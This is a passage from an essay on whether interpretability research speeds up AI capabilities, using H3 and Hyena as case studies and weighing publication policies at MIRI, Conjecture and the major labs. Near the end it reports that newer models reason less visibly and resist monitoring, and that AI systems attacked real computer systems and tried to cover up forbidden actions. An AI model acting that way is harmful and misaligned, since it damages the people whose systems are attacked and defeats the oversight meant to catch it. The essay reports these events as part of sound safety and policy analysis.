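where ⊙ multiplies two signals position by position and SSM₁ and SSM₂ are state space models. In the recall puzzle, SSM₁ remembers the previous symbol. When the layer reaches "2", that memory shows that "a" came just before, so the first multiplication lets the 2 through to SSM₂, which stores it. When "a" turns up again at the end, the multiplication by Q lets the stored 2 out.

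Fu and colleagues used Anthropic's finding that a simple copying skill matters a great deal in real language models to find out quickly what a rival to the transformer was missing. They did not copy a circuit out of a transformer, and they drew only partly on Anthropic's work, since they credit the recall puzzle to a 2016 paper.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, took the method further a few months later. They made the puzzles longer and harder, added others such as counting and arithmetic, and used the results to decide which properties of attention a replacement must keep. Hyena starts from a signal *z₁* and repeats one step as often as the designer likes:

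zₙ₊₁ = xₙ ⊙ (hₙ ∗ zₙ)

Here *hₙ* ∗ *zₙ* is a long convolution, a learned weighted sum over all earlier positions, and *xₙ* is another signal computed from the input. H3 is roughly the same procedure with two repetitions.

### What the new designs achieved

On ordinary web text, H3 nearly matched a transformer of similar size, which had a perplexity of 20.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues also tested hybrids that kept attention in two layers.

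| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 beats the older design by 3.0 points when neither uses attention, but by only 0.2 when each has two attention layers. Most of the hybrid's success therefore came from adding back a little attention, which someone could have tried without knowing about induction heads.

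The results that made H3 look like a capabilities advance came from hybrids. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters wrote text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer, because the running summary means the model doesn't have to look back over the whole text. Fu and colleagues also wrote much faster code for training state space models on graphics chips, and neither speedup has anything to do with interpretability.

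Hyena needed no attention layers. With 355 million parameters, it scored 9.2 on the Pile, against 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer, and took about 18% fewer operations to train (3.93 × 10¹⁹ instead of 4.77 × 10¹⁹). Poli and colleagues round this reduction to 20%. There was almost no reduction in their smaller pair of models.

Hyena's advantage was greatest on long texts. For 8,192 tokens, attention makes about 67 million comparisons, while an operation count that grows as *L* log₂ *L*, where *L* is the number of tokens, comes to about 106,000, or 630 times fewer. In practice, Hyena ran only about twice as fast as the best attention code at that length, because it uses chips less efficiently. It was slower on short texts, but 100 times as fast at 64,000 tokens.

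So interpretability contributed to a measurable gain. But all of Hyena's language models had fewer than a billion parameters, while GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Poli and colleagues called their results promising and hoped to scale up.

### What became of them

Worry about H3 prompted Hobbhahn and Chan to collect safety researchers' opinions in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023). Chan later wrote, in the discussion *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had reached the best models or held up at larger scale. He attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods given more computing power tend to beat structure built in by hand. He noted that a few structural ideas have lasted, such as skip connections,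 which let information bypass a layer.

The commenter who knew of only two language-model papers that turned interpretability into a capabilities gain, both from one lab, was almost certainly thinking of H3 and Hyena. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and Christopher Ré worked on both. The papers could reflect that group's taste as much as any general usefulness of interpretability.

The wider family of designs survived. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed later state space models among the transformer's notable rivals, but they did not say that induction heads had influenced these models.

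Chan also warned against reading much into the failure of any single idea, because few ideas in AI last. Suppose that one architecture idea in 50 does. If interpretability didn't help, two ideas inspired by it would both fail about 96% of the time. If it made ideas five times as likely to last, both would still fail 81% of the time. The two failures are therefore only weak evidence that interpretability is useless to model-builders. Chan added that the rare idea that does last could have a very large effect.

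### Gains since 2023

Apollo Research compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues for Schmidt Sciences, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. It devotes a section to making models faster to run, easier to train and more useful, and suggests several ways to do it:

- finding computations that a model can skip without changing its answer, which would speed it up;
- tracing how particular training examples influence a model, and choosing better data accordingly;
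- noticing from sudden drops in training error that a model has acquired a skill;
- changing only the components that matter for a task, so that further training needs fewer examples;
- designing components whose computations people understand better, for which the review cites H3.

The review supports these suggestions with references but reports no measured gains. It also says that interpretability had produced few tools that make the best systems safer in practice, and that developers still generally train, evaluate, monitor and debug AI systems without using their internals. Training and debugging are capabilities work, while evaluation and monitoring are mostly safety work, so neither kind of work was using interpretability much in January 2025.

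Several later results described in earlier sections come with numbers or a clear comparison.

| Work | Result | Compared with | Did general ability improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's training against a probe | Hallucinations roughly halved | The original model | Only if reliability counts |
| Anthropic's training of Haiku 4.5 on its reflections | Dishonesty score down from 0.25 to 0.07 | Haiku 4.5 before the training | No, the target was honesty |
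| Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests | Less than a ten-thousandth of the price | Language models given the same task | No, monitoring became cheaper |
| Venhoff and Arcuschin's base model that backtracks on cue | A substantial part of reasoning performance recovered | The full reasoning model | No, it still needs the reasoning model |

In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy also cites studies in which removing noisy weights improved a model, a gain its staff were happy to encourage. These cases show that interpretability's practical uses have moved from architecture to training and monitoring, where a lab can apply them to the model it already has, but none shows a cheaper frontier training run or a stronger frontier model. A lab that found a large gain this way would probably not publish it, so the public cases likely understate the actual gains.

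### The argument from trial and error

People who think interpretability adds little to capabilities usually argue that AI progress doesn't come from understanding. Hobbhahn and Chan take spillover seriously but mostly agree. They write that most advances came from high-level insights combined with trial and error, and that studies of particular networks had contributed to very few.

One commenter on their post went further, arguing that people who aren't trying to get more performance out of training probably won't do so by accident, because it is hard and many others are trying many things. Another participant replied that the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't working on weapons either. That example shows that basic research can have large unplanned effects, but not how often it does, and the first commenter's claim was about likelihood.

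*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argues that interpretability findings mostly help capabilities because capabilities are easier to advance than alignment. A reply said this may not follow, because one more approach may be worth nothing to capabilities research if it already has many that work, while a single workable approach to a hard problem such as alignment may be worth a great deal.

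To put numbers on the reply, suppose that each approach to a problem has a 20% chance of working, independently of the rest, and that *N* people are already trying others. One more approach raises the chance that somebody succeeds by

0.2 × 0.8ᴺ.

Adding one more approach raises the chance of solving a problem by almost 13 percentage points when only two are under way, but by about 0.2 points when there are already 20. An interpretability finding that offered one new approach to each problem would therefore help far more with the neglected problem.

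The argument that the gains would have come anyway works only if the approaches are substitutes. Getting a robot to walk may need only one method, but savings multiply when the goal is to make models cheaper to train. An architecture that saves 18% is worth having even if somebody else has just halved the cost of the data. Much capabilities research is of this second kind, so the argument weakens the worry about spillover without removing it.

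The history of H3 and Hyena mostly suggests that the gains would have come anyway. Poli and colleagues cite seven earlier attempts, published between 2019 and 2022, to reduce the computation attention requires. State space models, the recall puzzle and the idea of multiplying signals together already existed. A group that wanted to know why its models lagged behind transformers would probably have tested them on copying tasks before long. Anthropic's work gave the researchers a reason to start with those tasks, which perhaps saved some months on a line of research that has not displaced the transformer.

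### When experiments get expensive

The main reply to the argument from trial and error is that insights from interpretability become more attractive as experiments get more expensive. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* made this point, which came from a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others.

In a hypothetical example, one idea in 50 works. A full test uses 100 units of computing power. A smaller test uses 1 unit and passes every good idea, but also one bad idea in ten.

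Without the cheap test, a lab runs 50 full tests for each success, which costs 5,000 units. With it, the lab spends 50 units on cheap tests. On average one good idea and 4.9 bad ones pass, so the lab spends another 590 units on 5.9 full tests. The total is 640 units, about an eighth of the cost without the cheap test. If a full test also cost 1 unit, adding the cheap test would raise the total from 50 units to 55.9. Understanding which small tests predict success is therefore worth much more when full tests are expensive than when they are cheap.

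H3 and Hyena are good evidence for this mechanism. Poli and colleagues were surprised to find that the ranking of designs in tiny models on their puzzles matched the ranking in much larger models on real text. But labs have other tests that need little compute, mainly training a small version of the model and extrapolating from its score. Interpretability helps only where it leads to a better test than these, and nobody has shown how often it does. It can also lead to a misleading test. With two attention layers added, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by only 0.2 points of perplexity, despite its large lead on the puzzles.

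AI systems that do research, as in the feedback loop Amodei described in January 2026, change both sides of the argument. If AI agents can propose and code many experiments, trial and error needs fewer people, which seems to make theory less necessary. But agents don't make computing power cheaper, and Nanda expects it to become the bottleneck. In the example above, a lab with enough computing power for 100 full tests a year gets two successes if it picks ideas at random. If it uses the same computing power but screens ideas first, it gets about 16 successes but needs about 780 ideas. A human team would struggle to produce that many, but a large group of agents might manage it. Automation would then make good screening tests that use little computing power more valuable, as Habryka's side of the argument implies.

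If AI sped up research, each interpretability finding would bring advances forward by less time. A discovery that other researchers would have made two years later would come only about two and a half months later if research were ten times as fast. Those months may matter more, though, if powerful AI is close. Agents can also go back through published work and try ideas that no engineer had time for, so old interpretability findings that seemed not to help capabilities may still do so.

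### Has the field been too weak to matter?

Many researchers who see little spillover so far say interpretability has been too far behind the best models to be useful, which offers no reassurance about the future. Hobbhahn and Chan think better interpretability tools will help safety and capabilities roughly in proportion, so the lack of gains may only reflect that lag. Nanda told them much the same in 2023, although he thought interpretability work far better on balance than most capabilities research. He gave induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concerned him, but he would have been surprised if his own study of modular addition helped anybody build a stronger model.

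Another contributor, Lucius, thought that safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expected that understanding to bring massive capability gains, because researchers found today's architectures mostly by poorly educated guesswork and are probably nowhere near the limit of what the hardware allows.

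Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, disagreed that interpretability and capabilities go together. He pointed out that many techniques for making networks more interpretable, such as forcing them into separate modules, make them worse at their task. OpenAI's later experiment with very sparse models fits this pattern. But Casper was describing methods that change a model to make it readable. H3 came from studying ordinary transformers without changing them, which doesn't make them perform worse.

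James Payor, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, described a longer cycle. Interpretability helps people understand their networks a little better, and somebody then uses that understanding to design a better architecture or to scale up. The result is a new, more complicated network that people understand less. Others hoped that advances based on interpretability would at least be easier to interpret. Payor answered that a system built from well-understood parts can still be a mystery as a whole.

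Sharkey and colleagues note that most mechanistic interpretability has studied transformers. If that work inspired an architecture that replaced the transformer, some of the tools would have to be rebuilt. Sharkey and colleagues also report that certain methods carry over to some state space models, so the setback might be modest.

### What would change people's minds

People who think spillover is negligible have asked for one example of interpretability decisively influencing a substantial advance in the best models. Chan's comment implies that the advance would also have to still help at larger scale. A lab could settle this by training a large model with and without the relevant component and publishing the difference, but the labs able to do so have commercial reasons to keep the result private.

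People who expect spillover to grow with understanding are harder to prove wrong today, because a lack of gains is consistent with their view while the field is weak. Lucius's standard does imply a test. He would be wrong about the gains if someone wrote a readable program that performed as well as GPT-2 and engineers could not use it to make better models. Soares's forecast that capability gains come before safety would also fail if the same understanding were enough to certify a model as safe.

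A less demanding check is whether interpretability's uses for safety and capabilities grow together. Since 2023, Google has put probes into Gemini and Anthropic has used steering to audit Claude before release, while no public capabilities result has gone much beyond Hyena's. This is weak evidence against the claim that the two grow in proportion. But probes and steering need little understanding of how a network works, so this evidence applies less to ambitious reverse-engineering.

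The commenter who judged the whole field harmful in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, steering vectors, and thought that far more papers had applied the field to capabilities. Other participants named more alignment methods at the time, and more have appeared since. Someone who trusted the commenter's comparison in 2023 should be less pessimistic today, unless they think unpublished capability uses have grown faster.

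The argument from costly experiments would gain support if labs began using tests developed through interpretability research to decide which large training runs to do. It would lose support if AI agents kept finding improvements by trial and error at the same rate per unit of computing power.

Two participants in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about whether Olah's articles, which many university courses assign, make people better at building AI. They proposed asking good machine learning engineers which ten things they would recommend reading. One put the chance that any of Olah's interpretability work would make the combined top ten at about 20%. The other wanted odds of two to one before betting that it would, which implies a chance of at least a third. Their estimates were much closer than their arguments suggested, and a survey of a few hundred engineers would be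 an inexpensive way to resolve the disagreement.

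## Choose different research, or publish less?

The bet about Olah's articles came out of an argument over whether researchers should publish interpretability findings. Anyone who thinks the findings speed up AI could also ask whether to do the research at all. But safety organisations' rules on spillover, including Anthropic's on capabilities papers, are mostly about publication. MIRI adopted one of the earliest of these rules in 2018.

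### MIRI's closed rooms

In its *2018 Update*, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. At the time, MIRI's researchers were trying to replace vague concepts, such as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a task, with precise ones, rather than mainly studying neural networks. They called this work deconfusion.

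MIRI explained the risk of spillover by comparing alignment theories to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the rounding error can be. It doesn't make computers any faster, so an alignment theory like it would be safe to share as widely as possible. Engineers can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell which its own results would resemble, and thought the ideas that follow from an insight might take five or ten years to appear.

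By then, many of MIRI's researchers were already flinching away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't thought through. MIRI feared that these ideas might include most of the deep insights it was looking for. When it set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out, researchers reported that they could think more freely.

MIRI is one of the few recorded cases in which fear of spillover changed what people studied, and it treated this as a problem to fix. Under its new policy, researchers could have an idea, share it with colleagues, and assess the danger only before telling outsiders. Secrecy helped them pursue ideas that caution had kept them from exploring. The evidence is the researchers' own reports, and MIRI had other motives for the policy. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time.

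MIRI expected the policy to make recruiting harder, reduce feedback from other scientists, and leave it with less to show donors. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting such a policy years earlier.

### From hazardous information to interpretability

Safety researchers came to discuss the problem as one of "information hazards", or infohazards. *Information Hazards*, an index of forum posts on the subject, includes Vanessa Kosoy's 2020 post *Needed: AI infohazard policy*. The term suggests a remedy, because the obvious response to hazardous information is to stop it spreading.

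The AI safety company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022, after taking comments from Kosoy and others. The policy covers information that could bring AGI closer. Conjecture was sure that some of its alignment projects would produce such information, so it gave every project one of three labels. Staff could discuss a secret project only with named individuals and a private one only with named groups, while anyone could know about a public one.

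Conjecture applied the rules inside the company as well. If 30 people each have a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

Even if 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is only 74%. Conjecture's staff therefore told colleagues about a secret project only if they needed to know. To make a private project public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano as trusted outsiders.

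At Conjecture, a project's leader and an "infohazard coordinator" chose its secrecy label when it began. That would have been a good time to decide against the project, but the label only determined who could know about it. Any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities would start as secret and still go ahead. Conjecture did write that its coordinator should have a map of what the company was working on and "what we are intentionally not working on", but it gave no criteria for deciding what not to work on.

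Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan applied the same thinking to interpretability in April 2023, in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* They saw a strong case for publishing, because alignment probably needs many people to build on one another's work. Publication also attracts newcomers, and researchers check their work more carefully when they know strangers will read it. They weighed these benefits against the risk that a finding would help capabilities researchers, as induction heads had helped the designers of H3.

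Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no general rule would work and recommended "differential publishing". Under this approach, researchers publish low-risk findings widely but first show findings that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people. Hobbhahn and Chan also ranked the places to share findings by how many people each one reaches.

| Where the finding appears | Who reads it |
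|---|---|
| Private documents | A small circle that the author trusts |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Probably a higher share of people who care about alignment than at any other public venue |
| Public preprint | Academics, who rarely count blog posts as research |
| Major conference | The widest and most mixed audience |

The order can break down. Nanda's study of modular addition circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

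Hobbhahn and Chan also ranked research by risk. They considered basic insights into how networks work the riskiest, because these can lead to new architectures or training methods. They considered detection techniques such as probes less risky, and saw very little risk in a paper that finds one more circuit. They used this ranking only to advise on how widely to share finished work, though it could also have helped researchers choose projects.

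Two of the five people quoted discussed the choice of research anyway. Stephen Casper wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. If somebody must do it, he wanted it done by people who would not profit from the results. Nanda thought publication rules mattered less than which research people do and what the field admires. He wrote that most research that could directly cause harm if published is "probably just not worth doing!"

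The other three focused mainly on sharing. Lucius wanted the field to get used to non-disclosure agreements early, Soares favoured his closed network, and a contributor called Richard thought people should publish almost everything.

### Why withholding is easier

A lab that withholds a result can publish it later, but it cannot make a published result secret again. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advised caution by default. Giving up a topic is harder to undo than withholding a result, since a lab that changes its mind has to rebuild a team and its skills.

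Withholding also lets people decide after they have seen the result. Suppose a lab is considering 20 projects, each worth 2 units to safety if published. One of them will produce a finding that does 50 units of harm once model-builders use it, but nobody can tell in advance which one.

- If the lab runs all 20 and publishes everything, the total is 40 − 50 = −10.
- If it drops them all, the total is 0.
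- If it runs all 20 and withholds the harmful finding, the total is 19 × 2 = 38.

Deciding whether to publish each result is clearly the better option here. It also lets researchers keep their field, their jobs and their belief that the work matters, which helps to explain why organisations choose it.

### What withholding leaves undone

In the example, the withheld finding does no harm at all, which is realistic only if nobody who knows about it builds frontier models. It was roughly true of MIRI, which had no such models to improve. At Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, the colleagues who train the next model may hear about the finding. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the lab causes by using the finding itself. The total then becomes

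38 − 50*s*.

The total is 13 at *s* = ½ and zero at *s* = 0.76. If the lab is so far ahead that its own use does all the harm, the total is −12, which is worse than dropping the projects. It is also slightly worse than publishing everything, because safety researchers elsewhere don't get the finding.

Someone also has to recognise the dangerous result. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless. In the example, a reviewer who judges 19 of the 20 results correctly but misses the harmful one prevents no harm, despite being right 95% of the time.

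People also carry knowledge between companies. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026), 25% of those who left Google DeepMind over the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These employees may keep every document confidential and still remember which ideas worked.

Secrecy also slows the safety work, because tools improve when many people use them. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a good example. Some of the text positions over which it averages its matrix of derivatives give very noisy values, which spoil the average. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes

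J = Σₖ wₖ Jₖ,

where Jₖ is the average matrix for cluster *k* and wₖ is a learned weight. If each weight were simply the cluster's share of the positions, this would give back the original average. In practice the learned weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings.

The J++ lens also includes an improvement from the R-lens, a variant described on LessWrong. In tests, the new lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Exchanges like this depend on people being able to read about the method and try it. This refinement came within months of the original release, though one example doesn't prove that openness speeds up the whole field.

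Some commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post looked for a compromise. James Payor thought Anthropic's Transformer Circuits work was great but expected that publishing it had been harmful, partly because the work inspired Hyena. He suggested invitation-only workshops, or a website where authors choose their readers and readers promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission, though he couldn't quite picture the website working. Nanda argued that good papers draw other researchers into the field, and was surprised that Payor saw so little benefit in publishing.

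### Acting before the research starts

An organisation that wants to keep itself from using a finding has to act before the research is done. It can choose a topic less likely to produce such findings, give the work to a team that doesn't build frontier models, or, if it is a funder, decline the grant or attach conditions to it. Two invented cases show what difference these choices would make.

In the first, an interpretability team at a frontier lab searches training transcripts for cheating and finds that models learn nothing from one type of training task except how to cheat on it. Removing those tasks saves enough computing power to bring the lab's next model forward by three months. Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and that a published finding helps both equally.

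| Who makes the finding | If the lab keeps it private | If the lab publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading lab | Frontier moves 3 months sooner, lead grows to 9 months | Frontier moves 3 months sooner, lead stays at 6 |
| The lab behind it | Frontier doesn't move, lead shrinks to 3 months | Frontier moves 3 months sooner, lead stays at 6 |

Keeping a finding secret delays the frontier only if the trailing lab made it. If the leading lab made it, secrecy only widens that lab's lead. Someone who trusts the leading lab may like that, because the lab could spend the extra time on safety, but the most advanced model still arrives three months sooner.

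Acting earlier would mean not looking for such tasks, or keeping the findings from the people who run training. Either would prevent the gain, but the lab would still be training its models to cheat. The same correction makes the model more honest and saves computing power, so the lab has to decide whether catching the cheating is worth three months of acceleration. A publication review would not address that question, because it starts after the lab has made the gain.

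The second case is a grant for an open-source library that lets anyone read and change a model's activations. Withholding the library would defeat its purpose, so the funder has to weigh spillover before paying. It could use Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking and fund the functions that read activations, but not those that use the readings in training. This would only delay the spillover at best, since the code is open and anyone could add the missing functions. If the funder thinks the whole library would do net harm, its only option is to refuse the grant, which makes a difference only if nobody else funds the library.

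Acting early has drawbacks too. When MIRI's researchers tried to judge consequences in advance, they avoided a wide range of ideas. Nanda thought that tracking indirect effects, such as someone else building on a basic insight, was too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile. He did think researchers should ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models.

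An academic at the University of Melbourne wrote that his colleagues would publish either way, and that he would rather they published interpretability work than capabilities work. For those colleagues, choosing research to limit spillover would mean moving into interpretability, even if some of that work had dual uses.

The case for choosing different research is therefore strongest when the likely gain in capabilities is visible from the start, as with methods for training models more efficiently. A basic study with unpredictable consequences is better reviewed once the results are in, provided the people who see them aren't training the next frontier model. None of the three texts on disclosure sets such a condition for interpretability research, though Soares's network and Casper's preference for people without a financial stake both point towards one.

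### What the labs changed in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, but for commercial reasons. According to Fortune, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former scientists at the lab (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

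The rule was general, and Nanda's team kept publishing. Its posts on pragmatic interpretability and the paper on probes for Gemini all appeared after the report. Such an embargo could still delay an interpretability finding that helps build better models. Other companies would have to wait six months for the finding, while Google could use it immediately.

Commercial secrecy can also hold back information that matters for safety. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported researchers' claims that the lab had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A rule meant only to prevent spillover would not have covered either. The research firm Zeki, which compiled the figures on departures, thinks the stricter rules may also have made Google DeepMind less attractive to researchers.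 MIRI predicted the same effect on itself in 2018, though offers from rival labs may explain as much of the departures from DeepMind.

Anthropic was still sharing its interpretability methods in autumn 2026. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the J++ lens with its code and a public interactive demonstration. No frontier lab is known to have restricted its interpretability publishing because of spillover. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire could have reduced publishing without any new rule, since a company that buys a supplier of interpretability tools can keep the supplier's methods to itself.

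Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly pursued complete reverse-engineering, has changed what it studies. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that over the past year the team had moved substantially towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science. Nanda's team had announced a similar move a year earlier.

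One of Lindsey's reasons was that a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

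These are reasons to do more urgent safety work, and Lindsey did not present them as a response to spillover. As at Google DeepMind, the move probably makes the team's work less likely to produce a new architecture. But the team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, and that knowledge could help Anthropic train better models even if it doesn't publish the results.
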